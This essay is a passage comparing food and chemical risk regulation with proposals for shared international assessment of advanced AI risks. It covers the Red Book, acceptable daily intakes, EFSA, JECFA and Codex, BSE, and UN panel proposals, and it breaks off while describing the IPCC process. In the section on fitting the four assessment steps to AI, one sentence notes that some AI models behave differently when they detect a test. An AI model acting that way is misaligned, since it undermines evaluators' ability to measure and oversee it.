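# Shared AI risk assessment, separate national decisions: can the science be split from the policy?

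## What risk assessment and risk management are, and how regulators divide them

When governments regulate something that might hurt people, their work has two parts, risk assessment and risk management. Risk assessment means estimating what harm could occur, how likely it is and how sure we can be. Risk management means deciding what to do about a risk, including how much of it to accept. For example, a toxicologist assesses a risk by working out how much of a sweetener people can eat every day without harm, and a minister manages it by banning the sweetener or allowing it with a warning label.

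Food and chemical regulators have distinguished risk assessment from risk management for some forty years, and some governments have given the two tasks to different organisations. For food, an international committee of scientists assesses a substance once, and governments then decide what to allow at home. The same arrangement is appealing for artificial intelligence because testing an advanced model requires scarce experts, a lot of computing power and access to the developer's systems, and countries disagree about how tightly to regulate the technology. They could share one scientific assessment of the risks and still make their own rules, without first agreeing on the law. That only works if the science can be separated cleanly enough from the policy, and most of the evidence on whether it can comes from food and chemicals.

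### The four steps of an assessment

The standard vocabulary comes from *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which regulators call the Red Book after its cover. The National Research Council, which conducts studies for the US National Academy of Sciences, produced it because Congress wanted such a study. During the 1970s, the United States had passed many new health and environmental laws, and laboratories were finding suspect chemicals at lower and lower concentrations. Critics had attacked federal decisions on saccharin, nitrites in food, formaldehyde insulation and asbestos, and Congress had passed a special law to keep saccharin on the market. Some critics feared that agencies were letting the policy they wanted influence their reading of the science.

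Congress therefore wanted to know whether to separate the scientific analysis from the regulatory decision, whether a single organisation should assess risks for every agency, and whether all agencies should follow uniform guidelines. A committee of 14 studied these questions from October 1981 to January 1983. It found that people were using the same words for different things, so it first defined its terms. Risk assessment covers the possible harm to health and the uncertainty about it. Risk management includes comparing the regulatory options and working out their economic effects. The committee thought risk management could not avoid value judgements about how much risk is acceptable and what costs of control are reasonable.

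The committee then broke assessment into four steps.

*Hazard identification* is finding out whether the thing can cause the harm. A hazard is something that can cause harm, whatever the chance that it does. Studies of exposed people give the most convincing evidence, but they are rare. When the committee wrote, scientists had definitely linked fewer than 30 agents to cancer in humans, while some 1,500 reportedly caused it in animals. They had tested only about 7,000 of the more than five million known substances. Assessors mostly have to rely on studies of rats and mice, with some help from quick laboratory tests for genetic damage and comparisons with the molecular structure of known carcinogens.

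*Dose-response assessment* means estimating how the harm grows with the dose. In the usual cancer test of the time, researchers gave one group of animals the highest dose it could tolerate, a second group half that dose and a third group none. People are usually exposed to far smaller doses, so assessors have to extrapolate from high doses to low ones and from animals to humans. Both steps are open to dispute. Some scientists objected, for instance, that a very high dose can overwhelm the body's ability to break a chemical down and so cause effects that a small dose never would.

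*Exposure assessment* measures or estimates which people take in the substance, how much, how often, and for how long. For a new chemical, the exposures are hypothetical. Assessors may also estimate how much a proposed control would reduce exposure, which brings their work close to risk management.

*Risk characterisation* combines the earlier steps into an estimate of how many people will suffer the effect under given conditions, along with the uncertainty accumulated in those steps.

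An assessment can stop at hazard identification if the assessors find no harmful effect, or if the law requires the agency to act on the hazard alone. The Delaney clause in American food law, which forbids additives that cause cancer in people or animals, is the usual example of such a law. At many points in an assessment, the data are insufficient and the assessors have to choose an assumption to continue. The National Research Council called the choices that guide an assessment at these points *risk assessment policy*, a separate category between the science and the decision.

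### From a rat study to a daily limit

An invented case makes the method easier to follow. Suppose a company wants to sell a new food colouring. In a long feeding study, rats that eat 10 milligrams of it per kilogram of body weight a day show no ill effect, while rats on higher doses do. The assessors take the 10 mg as their starting point and divide it by a safety factor of 100. The result is the acceptable daily intake (ADI), the amount of a substance that they judge safe to eat every day for a lifetime:

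10 mg per kg ÷ 100 = 0.1 mg per kg of body weight a day

0.1 mg per kg × 60 kg = 6 mg a day for a 60 kg adult

Suppose dietary surveys show that the heaviest adult consumers eat 3 mg of the colouring a day, half of the ADI. A 15 kg child would reach the limit at 1.5 mg, so the assessors would also look closely at children's intake. If that is low too, the risk looks small, but each government still has to decide whether to allow the colouring. One might approve it on these numbers, and another might decide that brighter sweets are not worth even a small risk.

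Real cases look much the same. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), which assesses food additives and veterinary drugs for two UN agencies, recently re-evaluated the preservative natamycin. According to the trade magazine Food Safety, new rat studies found no adverse effect at 26 mg per kg of body weight a day over a year. Dividing by a safety factor of 100 gives 0.26 mg per kg, and the committee kept its existing acceptable daily intake (ADI) of 0 to 0.3 mg per kg.

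The 100 is partly a judgement. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) traces it to Lehman and Fitzhugh, two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, who proposed it in the 1950s. JECFA adopted it in 1957 as an arbitrary factor that would be adequate "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary". The committee expected it to cover differences between species, the small number of test animals compared with people, the variety of human illness, poor knowledge of what people eat, and the chance that additives do more harm together than apart. By the early 1980s experts were justifying the same 100 differently, as a factor of 10 for the difference between animals and humans multiplied by another 10 for differences among humans. This explanation no longer included the concern about combinations of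 additives.

Later attempts to base the factor on data still relied on judgement. In 1993 the toxicologist Andrew Renwick split each factor of ten into two smaller ones, one for how the body handles a chemical and one for how sensitive the tissues are to it. According to Martin and colleagues, Renwick conceded that the few data available would have justified a full ten for just one part of the animal-to-human difference, but he chose values that multiplied back to 100. The starting dose also depends on how the study was designed. A study with few animals or widely spaced doses tends to miss small effects and so to yield a higher "no effect" level. Martin and colleagues conclude that nobody can say whether an ADI delivers the protection regulators generally have in mind, which is a risk of roughly one extra case in 100,000 to one in a million. The World Health Organization has described the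 ADI as an expression of opinion that carries no guarantee of absolute safety.

A recent European case shows how much expert judgement can affect a safety limit. Trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) is a breakdown product of refrigerant gases and some pesticides. In *Scientific Report on consumer health‐based guidance values for trifluoroacetic acid*, Cavelier, Coja and colleagues (2026) set a new acceptable daily intake (ADI) for it on behalf of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). They started from 8.6 mg per kg of body weight a day, a cautious statistical estimate of the dose that lowers a thyroid hormone in rats by 20%. They divided this by the usual 100, and then by a further 5 because nobody had run a two-year cancer study or tested whether exposure early in life weakens the immune system. They described the choice of 5 as expert judgement. The resulting ADI is 0.017 mg per kg for the sodium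 salt that the rats ate, or 0.014 mg per kg for the acid itself, which is 0.84 mg a day for a 60 kg adult.

EFSA's previous ADI, set in 2017, was 0.05 mg per kg for the salt, about three times the new one. The starting dose fell only slightly, from 9.9 to 8.6 mg per kg. Most of the tightening comes from the extra factor, which rose from 2 to 5. The new studies gave the assessors reason to worry about the immune system, but the assessors chose how much to tighten the limit in response.

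An ADI is still useful even though it rests on a convention, because when everybody applies the convention in the same way, it gives comparable answers for thousands of substances. But two countries can share an ADI only if they also share that convention. The method also depends on there being a dose below which a substance has no effect, which regulators do not generally assume for chemicals that cause cancer.

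### Three ways to divide the work

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does both tasks. Its scientists assess the chemicals, and its Administrator, whom the president appoints, is responsible for the rules. Within the agency, the separation is between kinds of analysis. In its history of the subject, EPA describes an early document on the cancer risks of pesticides that recommended analysing the health data independently of the economic impact, and says that it built principles from the Red Book into its practice. The Red Book's committee also preferred to keep the two tasks distinct but in the same agency.

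Demortain (2010) points out in *The Many Meanings of 'Standard'* that many governments adopted the distinction but ignored the advice about organisation. The clearest case is the European Union, where, under the general food law of 2002, EFSA assesses food risks but does not make the rules. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the rules and adopts them with the involvement of the member states. The two bodies are separate, and the Commission sends EFSA formal requests for assessments. For TFA, the Commission asked EFSA to review the ADI, EFSA called for data and collected 170 studies and position papers, and a working group of experts produced the number. The Commission and the member states then decide what to do about TFA in food.

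The EU has a second agency for chemicals in general, the European Chemicals Agency. Its Committee for Risk Assessment gives opinions on the dangers of a substance. When the EU is considering a restriction, the agency's Committee for Socio-economic Analysis also gives an opinion on the costs and benefits. The Commission then decides, again with the member states. TFA has been through this system too. Germany proposed in June 2024 that the EU classify it as toxic to reproduction, and in June 2026, as Cavelier and colleagues report, the risk committee recommended a classification for harm to the unborn child. By the Red Book's definitions, the economists on the socio-economic committee are doing part of risk management, although they only advise. The EU therefore separates advising from deciding, which is not quite the same as separating assessment from management.

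The international food system spreads the work even more widely. JECFA, which has met since 1956, now covers contaminants and natural toxins as well as additives and veterinary drugs. Its members serve as experts, while governments adopt food standards in a separate body, the Codex Alimentarius Commission (Codex). The Commission's *Working Principles for Risk Analysis* assign risk assessment primarily to expert bodies like JECFA and risk management to the Commission and its committees. The governments said this "functional separation" was meant to protect the integrity of the science, avoid confusion about who does what, and reduce conflicts of interest. They added that assessors and managers must still talk to each other for the system to work.

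The same principles use the Red Book's four steps, with "hazard characterisation" in place of dose-response assessment. They require the experts to report their uncertainties and assumptions and to record any minority opinion, and they leave the managers to decide what the uncertainty means for the rule. The managers may also weigh other legitimate factors, but only if these bear on consumers' health or fair trade.

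For a veterinary drug, JECFA sets an ADI and recommends a maximum residue limit (MRL), the highest amount of the drug's residue allowed in a food such as beef or milk. Governments in Codex then debate the limit and may adopt it as an international standard. Finally, each government decides what to permit at home. The Codex step is a collective political decision that comes between the shared science and the national decisions. Codex standards do not bind governments by themselves, but the World Trade Organization's SPS Agreement, which requires food and health measures that restrict trade to rest on science, gives countries a reason to take them seriously.

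### How far the steps fit AI

An AI model is not a food additive, but the four steps have rough counterparts.

| Step | For a chemical | Nearest counterpart for AI | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Can it cause the harm? | Capability test: can the model do something dangerous? | A low score may reflect a weak test |
| Dose-response | How does harm grow with the dose? | Threat scenario: how would the ability lead to harm, and how much? | There is no dose, and people adapt |
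| Exposure | Who takes in how much? | Deployment and exposure: who can use the model, with what tools and safeguards? | Access can change overnight |
| Risk characterisation | How many people will fall ill, and how sure are we? | Overall judgement of likelihood and severity | There are few past cases to check it against |

The fit is best at the top of the table. A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as finding a flaw in software or giving correct advice on growing a dangerous virus. Like an animal study, it can reveal a hazard before anyone is harmed. But the score depends on elicitation, the work testers do to draw out a model's best performance. Better instructions, more attempts or extra software tools can turn a failure into a success. Toxicology has a similar problem, because a small study can miss a real effect, but it has agreed protocols for how many animals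 to use and for how long. An AI model is also less stable than a chemical such as sodium trifluoroacetate, which is the same substance in every laboratory and will be the same next year, because a developer can update the model within weeks of the test or connect it to new tools.

The comparison nearly fails at dose-response. Unlike rats in an experiment, criminals and the people who defend against them change their plans when they learn what is being measured, and some AI models behave differently when there are signs of a test. A threat scenario describes how a capability might lead to damage: who would use the model, what else they would need, and what would stop them. It relies more on reasoning about people than on a curve fitted to data, and two careful teams could write quite different scenarios for the same capability.

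Exposure looks more familiar while a developer controls the model, because the developer can count users and describe safeguards. Once the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it run, anyone with suitable computers can copy the model and remove the safeguards, and no regulator can recall it as it would a batch of beef.

AI also has no equivalent of the ADI. Companies and governments do use risk thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which some action is meant to follow. But nobody sets them by dividing a no-effect level by an agreed factor, because AI has neither. An AI assessment that ended in a single shared number would need more judgement than an ADI, which already needs a fair amount.

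Several bodies now do some part of this work:

- The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models and does not regulate them.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the American government's AI evaluation body.
- The EU's AI Office sits inside the European Commission and applies the EU AI Act's rules to the makers of general-purpose models, so it has both tasks under one roof, as EPA does.
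- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, brings national bodies of this kind together to work on methods of testing.
- The International AI Safety Report is a review of the evidence by independent experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.
- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) consists of 40 experts appointed under a General Assembly resolution of 2025.

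The last two come closest to JECFA because their independent experts assess the evidence for many governments at once. But they review published research on AI in general, while JECFA evaluates one substance at a time. None of the six does the job of Codex, where governments use an expert assessment to negotiate a common standard.

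## The case for one shared assessment and separate national decisions

People who want to separate the science from the decision usually begin with BSE (bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or "mad cow disease"), a fatal brain disease that vets identified in British cattle in 1986. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food judged whether British beef was safe to eat, but it was also supposed to help British farming prosper, and a public warning would have hurt the industry. Ministers kept telling the public that beef was safe until March 1996, when the government announced that BSE was the most likely cause of a new human brain disease. That disease, variant CJD, has killed more than 170 people in Britain.

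The ministry did have outside experts, in the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee. A public inquiry under the judge Lord Phillips later examined how the government had used them. According to a commentary on the inquiry, *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD* (2003), ministers and officials decided in December 1995, less than four months before the government's announcement, to use the committee to "try to get the message across that beef was safe". Its chair, John Pattison, was invited to write to a newspaper. Having a separate group of scientists wasn't enough, because the ministry could still use their good name for its own purposes.

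### How the European Union answered BSE

The European Union had similar trouble. Its scientific committees relied on secretariats inside the European Commission, which also drafted the rules. In 1999 contaminated animal feed caused another scandal, the Belgian dioxin crisis. According to DTU National Food Institute's *The European Food Safety Authority EFSA*, the lesson was that assessing a risk should not be confused with being responsible for dealing with a scandal.

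The European Commission's *White Paper on Food Safety* (2000) proposed a new authority that would give scientific advice and inform the public but make no rules. David Byrne, the commissioner responsible, gave the reason in The Irish Times' *EU hopes safety body will clean up food industry*: "you must separate assessment from management, scientists from politicians". He contrasted this with the US Food and Drug Administration, which does both.

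The Commission's main argument for keeping decisions away from the new authority was democratic. Legislation depends on what a society wants as well as on science, and voters can hold politicians to account for it more easily than they can an independent agency. Separation was meant to protect voters from unelected experts as much as to protect the experts from politicians. The Commission also had two practical reasons. It wanted to keep control of inspection and enforcement, and an independent authority could not have made rules without changes to the EU's treaties. The democratic argument would also apply to a new international body for AI, but the practical reasons would matter little.

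The plan became law in the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), which created EFSA. The regulation defines risk as a function of the probability and severity of a harmful effect on health. Risk assessment must be independent, objective and transparent. Risk management is "distinct" from assessment and may draw on social, economic, traditional, ethical and environmental considerations as well as the science. If an assessment points to possible harm but the science remains uncertain, decision-makers may take provisional precautions while they wait for better evidence.

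Several details of EFSA's design seem to respond to what had gone wrong in Britain. EFSA can publish its own conclusions and speak to the public directly, while the Commission explains the decisions. EFSA recruits independent scientists through open calls to serve on the panels that write its opinions. The original management board had 14 members and a representative of the Commission, with no seat reserved for any country, although a later reform gave every member state its own representative. The Commission, the European Parliament and the member states can all request opinions. A ministry that wanted to calm the public could still quote EFSA selectively, but EFSA could correct it the same day.

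EFSA itself thinks the change worked very well. In a 2014 article on its website, reprinted as Food Safety News' *Risk Assessment vs. Risk Management* (2014), it said the separation had "transformed the safety of Europe's food" and that food was safer than ever. Two years earlier, its executive director, Catherine Geslain-Lanéelle, made much the same claim in Food Ingredients First's *EFSA welcomes declaration of support from advisory forum* (2012), crediting the decision to put independent assessment at the centre of policy-making.

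In both statements the agency is judging its own founding principle, and it gives no figures to support its opinions. European food may well have become safer, but the 2002 regulation also required businesses to trace their ingredients and withdraw unsafe products, so it is hard to say how much of any improvement came from separating the scientists from the politicians. It is easier to believe that the separation made it clearer who was responsible for what. EFSA gives the example of genetically modified crops, where its role ends after it evaluates the safety of an application, and the Commission and member states then decide whether to authorise the crop.

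The EU is also an awkward model for separate national decisions, because its lawmakers mostly wanted common ones. The regulation's preamble says that food can move freely inside the EU only if safety requirements "do not differ significantly" from one member state to another. One purpose of EFSA was to stop countries from using scientific disagreements to justify trade barriers. However, the EU kept more freedom to differ from the rest of the world. Its food law has to take international standards into account, but it can depart from them if they would give Europeans a different level of protection from the one the EU has chosen. This external arrangement is closer to what people have in mind for AI, where governments would share expert work and each would choose its own level of protection.

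### One probability and two decisions

A simple rule explains why two governments can read the same assessment and reasonably do different things. Let *p* be the probability of a harm, *L* the loss if it happens, and *C* the cost of preventing it. A government should act if the expected loss is greater than the cost of acting:

p × L > C

Suppose assessors find a 1% chance that criminals will use a new AI model to cause $10 billion of damage in each of two countries. Each country's expected loss is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. Both are considering a precaution that would prevent the damage, such as keeping the model off the market until its developer adds better safeguards, but the precaution would cost them different amounts.

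| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the harm | 1% | 1% |
| Loss if it happens | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Expected loss | 100 million | 100 million |
| Cost of the precaution | 60 million | 300 million |
| Decision | Act | Do not act |

Country A pays 60 million to avoid an expected loss of 100 million, which is a good deal. Country B would have to pay 300 million for the same benefit, perhaps because many of its companies already depend on the model. Neither government has misunderstood the science or needs to persuade the other.

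Dividing both sides of the rule by *L* gives each country's break-even probability, C ÷ L. For country A this is 60 million divided by 10 billion, or 0.6%. For country B it is 3%. The assessors' 1% falls between them. Weather forecasts work the same way. A 30% chance of frost may be enough for one farmer to cover the crop and too little for a neighbour with a hardier one, and the forecaster doesn't need to know about either farm. Country B would make the same choice at 2% as at 1%, so an assessment can be useful to it without being exact.

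A shared assessment should therefore report the probability of damage and describe that damage, so that each government can apply its own break-even probability. Assessors who report only that a model is "safe" or "too dangerous" have chosen a break-even probability on everybody's behalf. They should preferably describe the damage as deaths, illnesses or days without electricity, since governments may put different values on those.

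Few precautions work perfectly. If this one prevented only half the expected loss, it would save 50 million, and country A should no longer pay 60 million for it. How well a precaution works is mostly a factual question, so the assessors could help estimate it, although the answer may depend on how well each country enforces its rules. A government might also treat a ruinous loss as worse than the arithmetic suggests, as people do when they pay more for home insurance than their expected loss from a fire. If country B counted every dollar of a catastrophic loss as four, its expected loss would rise to 400 million and it would act after all. The government would choose that weighting, and the assessors' estimate of 1% would stay the same.

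### Cost, access, credibility and sovereignty

A shared assessment saves money and experts' time. When the European Commission proposed the European Food Safety Authority, the Commission's own scientific committees had produced about 256 opinions since a reorganisation in 1997 and couldn't keep up with demand. They had managed the dioxin crisis only by delaying other work. The shortage of experts is probably worse in AI, because many of them work for the companies that build the models. Separate national testing would also require a developer to give dozens of governments access to a system it wants to keep secure.

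Sharing matters most to countries that couldn't assess the risks themselves. The Commission promised that national food bodies would have access to a scientific base "of the highest possible calibre", which would have been worth more to a small country than to France or Germany. Without a similar base for AI, a government with no evaluators must take the word of the developer or of a larger government. It keeps the legal right to decide but has little to base its decision on.

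Supporters also expect governments to trust a shared assessment more than one from a single country. If only American testers find an American model safe, not everyone will be reassured, and the same goes for a Chinese model and Chinese testers. The Commission hoped that national agencies would understand and accept EFSA's analysis more readily if they took part in it. It also thought that EFSA had to be independent and that everyone concerned had to believe it was.

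A trusted assessment also makes it harder for politicians to present their policy choices as scientific conclusions. The minister in country B cannot tell voters that there is no danger when the published probability is 1%. The honest defence is that the precaution costs too much, which voters can dispute. British ministers in 1995 did not have to make that argument, because they were telling people that beef was safe.

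The last advantage is that countries can join without giving up control. The EU left the national food agencies in place when it set up EFSA because, as The Irish Times reported, governments were extremely sensitive about them. For AI, a government that would never accept a foreign body's ban may still accept its test results. The drawback is that a shared assessment doesn't by itself oblige anyone to act, even if one country's decision exposes another to harm.

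### The proposals for AI

Before any government had opened an AI safety institute, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four bodies that the world might need. Its authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. One body, a Commission on Frontier AI, would bring experts together to establish what was known about the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. Another, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set international standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance. Assessment and rule-making would therefore belong to different organisations, roughly as they do in JECFA and Codex.

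Ho and colleagues wanted a "clear buffer" between the commission's experts and the policymakers who represented their states' interests. They suggested that the commission try to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, an aim borrowed from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science. But they were not very confident that this would work for AI. A recent IPCC assessment had drawn on 14,000 scientific papers, and there was far less research on the risks of advanced AI. Without an established science to rely on, the experts would find it harder to resist political pressure. Ho and colleagues concluded that a commission with broad political representation might fail to build a scientific consensus, and that less formal expert panels might keep up better with the technology.

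Ho and colleagues also thought that inconsistent national rules could slow the spread of useful AI, and that weak rules in one country could endanger others, so they proposed that their second organisation set standards and help align national regulation. Someone who wants countries to keep making separate decisions can support the commission without the second organisation, but Ho and colleagues offered the two as complementary.

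A few months later, in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) called for countries to work together on evaluations. An expert review can summarize the literature on AI in general, but a country's decision may depend on what one particular model can do, which an evaluation can test.

In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative published *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. The paper expresses doubt that any single institution could bring the world to scientific agreement. It recommends a broad UN report, which would have political legitimacy, and a narrower report, led by independent scientists, on advanced AI. The two would be coordinated but separate, so that governments' involvement in the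 first would not compromise the second.

The Oxford group made a more specific proposal while governments were negotiating what became the UN Panel. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, recommended an expert committee of 15 to 20 people with no direct ties to industry or government. Four working groups would supply it with evidence on capabilities and risks, AI's effects on society, access to the technology, and development. A council of 40 member states would approve the experts and the annual report. Morse and colleagues thought the panel's work should be "objective and technocratic rather than political or value-laden".

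Two of their suggestions are difficult to reconcile with that. The working group on capabilities and risks would propose possible thresholds for evaluating both. A scale that only sorts models by ability would be harmless, like a scale for the strength of earthquakes. But a risk threshold is meant to trigger action, and under the decision rule the right level depends on what the action costs. Suppose the scientists recommended acting at 2%. That would be too late for country A, which should act at 0.6%, and too early for country B, which should wait until 3%. Scientists who propose a risk threshold are therefore managing risk as well as assessing it, even if they call the threshold only a possibility.

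The other suggestion mixes policy into the science by giving governments power over the annual report. Any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent, and two-thirds of the council could rewrite the text against the experts' wishes. Morse and colleagues defended this as a way to win political support without the IPCC's slow search for consensus. They may be right that governments pay more attention to a report they have approved. But if 27 of the 40 states can change a finding, readers cannot be sure whether a sentence reflects the evidence or a vote. The footnotes seem a better idea, because they let a government disagree in public without changing the experts' words. As another safeguard, the working groups would publish their own reports without needing the council's approval, so anyone could compare them with the final version.

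After the UN agreed in August 2025 to create the panel, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the United Nations University argued more directly for separate decisions in the Global Observatory article *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*. Fournier-Tombs pointed out that countries differ in their exposure to AI and their appetite for risk. A country that barely uses AI has less to lose when AI fails, and one that is keen on innovation may tolerate more danger. The panel could still give them a common understanding to start from, while "remaining neutral on what specific policies to adopt".

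Differences in exposure complicate the idea of a single shared number. In the example above, countries A and B face the same 1% chance of the same loss, but a country with old hospital computers and no cyber defence team might face a 3% chance from the same model. Fournier-Tombs therefore considered several ways to combine global and national work. The UN could assess risk country by country, which would help governments with few resources but be expensive. Governments could assess themselves and report back, which would use their local knowledge but produce results of uneven quality. Or the UN could collect the data and leave the analysis to each country. For AI, the most practical division may be to share the assessment of the model and let each country estimate its own exposure, much as countries can share an acceptable daily intake and still survey what their own people eat.

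### A probability without values

All of these proposals assume that the assessors can state the probability without using anybody's values. In the decision rule, a government's values affect how large it judges the loss and the cost of acting to be. If values also affect the probability, the assessors have already made part of the decision.

While the EU was setting up EFSA, Jacques Delors, a former president of the European Commission, questioned whether a clear line between scientific advice and political decisions removed the need to think further about regulating risk under uncertainty. He raised the question in his foreword to a study of food safety by François Lafond.

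The example of the two countries shows why uncertainty is the difficulty. Suppose the evidence about the AI model is thin, and competent experts could defend any probability from 0.5% to 4%. Assessors who are most afraid of missing a real danger might report 4%, for an expected loss of 400 million, and both countries act. Assessors who are more worried about raising a false alarm might report 0.5%, for an expected loss of 50 million, and neither country acts. The evidence and the governments' costs are the same in both cases, but the decisions differ because the assessors fear different errors. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk.

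The assessors could report the whole range instead, and most supporters of the split would want them to. That would return the choice to the governments, but neither could decide from the range alone, because both 60 million and 300 million lie between 50 million and 400 million. Somebody also has to decide which experts are competent and which estimates are too far-fetched to include.

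## The case for keeping assessors and decision-makers in contact

A minister who receives an estimate of 0.5% to 4% will want to ask the assessors which evidence supports the higher figure and whether another month of testing would narrow the range. Asking is harder when the assessors work for a separate organisation, especially an international one. Many risk specialists therefore accept the distinction between assessment and management but don't want to separate the people who do the two jobs. The Red Book of 1983 contains the best-known statement of this view.

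### What the Red Book recommended

*Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment*, the third chapter of the National Academies' Red Book, compares specific proposals put to Congress. A bill called H.R. 638 would have set up a panel of 15 full-time scientists, outside the regulatory agencies, to settle scientific disputes within 90 days. Its findings would have bound the agencies. The American Industrial Health Council, an industry group, preferred a purely advisory panel of 15 part-time scientists under the National Academy of Sciences.

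The committee supported neither. In *Recommendations*, the final chapter of the National Academies book, it told agencies to maintain "a clear conceptual distinction" between assessing a risk and considering what to do about it. But it did not recommend any particular structure, and it opposed moving assessment to an organisation completely separate from the regulators.

The committee based this on a review of four American agencies, mostly as they worked in the 1970s. Some kept both tasks in one office, some had a separate unit for assessment, and some relied on outside bodies. The committee found no clear evidence that more separation meant less political influence on the science. Its members admitted they had little data and relied heavily on their own experience. They also chose not to study other countries, because they thought political systems differed too much for the lessons to carry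 over. That is a reason to be careful about applying their advice to an international body.

The committee's arguments may apply to AI better than its evidence does. Assessors have to know which controls a regulator is considering before they can estimate people's exposure under each one, and new options tend to come up during the discussion. The regulator has to understand how good the evidence is and how much the result depends on the assumptions. Separate organisations also have different priorities and timetables, so the assessment may arrive late or answer a slightly different question. The committee had seen these problems when agencies used outside assessments, including some by the National Research Council itself.

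A regulator also needs its own scientists to interpret what it receives. Congress expected the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which sets American workplace rules, to base its health standards on the work of a separate research institute. But a court told the agency to review the studies itself, and it began doing its own assessments. Governments that share an AI assessment would save money by not repeating every test, but they may still need a few people who can tell a strong result from a weak one.

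The committee's most important objection was that the science would still involve policy choices after separation. Assessors choose assumptions where data are lacking, and they would keep doing so in the new organisation, which would "have to become politically accountable". A national body can answer to a parliament, but it is much less clear who would hold an international panel of AI experts to account.

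The committee suggested other protections. An agency should publish a written assessment before it decides, have independent scientists review it, and follow guidelines fixed in advance, so that nobody can choose the assumptions to suit a particular case. The agency would not have to accept the reviewers' criticisms, but it would have to discuss the important ones in public. These protections could all work for AI without a new organisation.

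The committee did recommend that agencies interested in the same hazard prepare a joint assessment, written mainly by their own scientists. A federal panel had already done this for formaldehyde, a chemical used in plywood and insulation, and the committee thought it had worked well. The agencies did not then adopt parallel rules, which the committee thought was fine because the agencies had different considerations to weigh. This was a small success for shared science and separate decisions, although the agencies all belonged to one government.

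### How a distinction became a separation

The Red Book came out during a crisis at EPA. Under its administrator, Anne Gorsuch, the agency had concluded that formaldehyde posed no significant risk to workers, although the evidence was less reassuring. Goldstein, in *Risk Assessment and the Interface Between Science and Law*, recalls a widespread perception that EPA was using science for political ends. The Reagan administration replaced Gorsuch with William Ruckelshaus, who made it a priority to separate the science of assessing risks from the policy of managing them. These circumstances made it easy to remember the Red Book as a call for separation.

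In *Risk Assessment and Risk Management*, Sedman and Hadley (1992) objected to separating risk assessors from decision-makers. They pointed out that we want the doctor who treats us to understand the diagnosis. They also recalled that garages offering only an unbiased diagnosis of car trouble had appeared about twenty years earlier, but they could find essentially none left in the Sacramento telephone directory. They blamed the loss of the space shuttle Challenger partly on managers who did not know enough about the risks.

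Sedman and Hadley chose these analogies to make a point, and they conceded that explaining the outcomes by organisation alone would be a vast oversimplification. Challenger is also an awkward example for them, because the engineers and managers were in contact. The engineers argued against the launch in a conference call with managers the night before, and the managers overruled them.

Warner North, who had served on the Red Book committee, thought readers had misunderstood the report. According to the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993), he told a workshop that the committee had advocated a conceptual distinction, not separation, and that practice had arguably gone too far. Agencies were using simple procedures, suitable for a first screening of chemicals, to support major decisions that deserved a closer look at the science.

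The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), from a new committee, restated the Red Book's advice. It called physical separation of assessment and decision-making "inadvisable", which was rather stronger than the 1983 committee's position. That committee had rejected a wholly separate organisation but left agencies free to arrange their own offices. The 1994 committee also recorded, without endorsing it, some critics' complaint that assessment was too far removed from decisions when one EPA office published toxicity values for the agency's other offices to use in their rules.

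### Assessments that answer the wrong question

Later committees were more concerned with who chose the assessors' questions than with where the assessors worked. *Understanding Risk*, published by the National Academies in 1996, distinguished "getting the science right" from "getting the right science". Assessors can do excellent work on a question that has no bearing on any decision. The committee wanted officials, experts and the people affected to agree early about what they needed to know, since the public may be worried about something the scientists never planned to measure. It also insisted on protecting the analysis from political pressure to change the findings.

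In 2009 the National Academies went further in *Science and Decisions*, a study EPA had requested. By then some major chemical assessments were taking more than ten years. EPA had been working on its assessment of trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent, since the 1980s, and the formaldehyde assessment had a similar history. The committee kept the Red Book's four steps but wanted EPA to begin by listing what it could do about a problem. Assessors would then estimate how much each option would reduce the risk, and someone would check afterwards whether the results helped EPA choose between the options.

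This can change decisions like those of the two imaginary countries in the previous section. Each faced an expected loss of 100 million, and the first assessment led country A to keep the AI model off the market and country B to do nothing.

Now suppose the officials also ask about a milder precaution, such as checking customers' identities before letting them use the model's most dangerous abilities. The assessors test it and estimate that it would prevent 70% of the loss. It costs 10 million in country A and 50 million in country B.

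| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit of keeping the model out | 100 − 60 = 40 million | 100 − 300 = −200 million |
| Net benefit of customer checks | 70 − 10 = 60 million | 70 − 50 = 20 million |
| Best choice | Customer checks | Customer checks |

Both governments now prefer the checks, although neither the risk from the model nor their own values have changed. The first assessment left out a question they needed answered, and the assessors might not have thought of it themselves.

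This contact also gives managers a chance to steer the results. The 2009 committee recognized this and said that managers' preferences must not inappropriately influence the assessment. The rule is sensible, but there is no sharp line between choosing a question and influencing the answer. For example, an official who asks only about cheap precautions won't learn from the assessment what an expensive one could do.

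The problem is harder with many governments, because they have different options and want different questions answered. Climate science has the most developed procedure for handling this.

### How governments and scientists share the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, is an organisation of governments that relies on scientists to write its reports. The two groups are in contact at nearly every stage:

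1. Governments agree on the outline of each report, including its chapters and the main topics.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts. The IPCC's Bureau, a group of scientists whom the governments elect, selects the authors.
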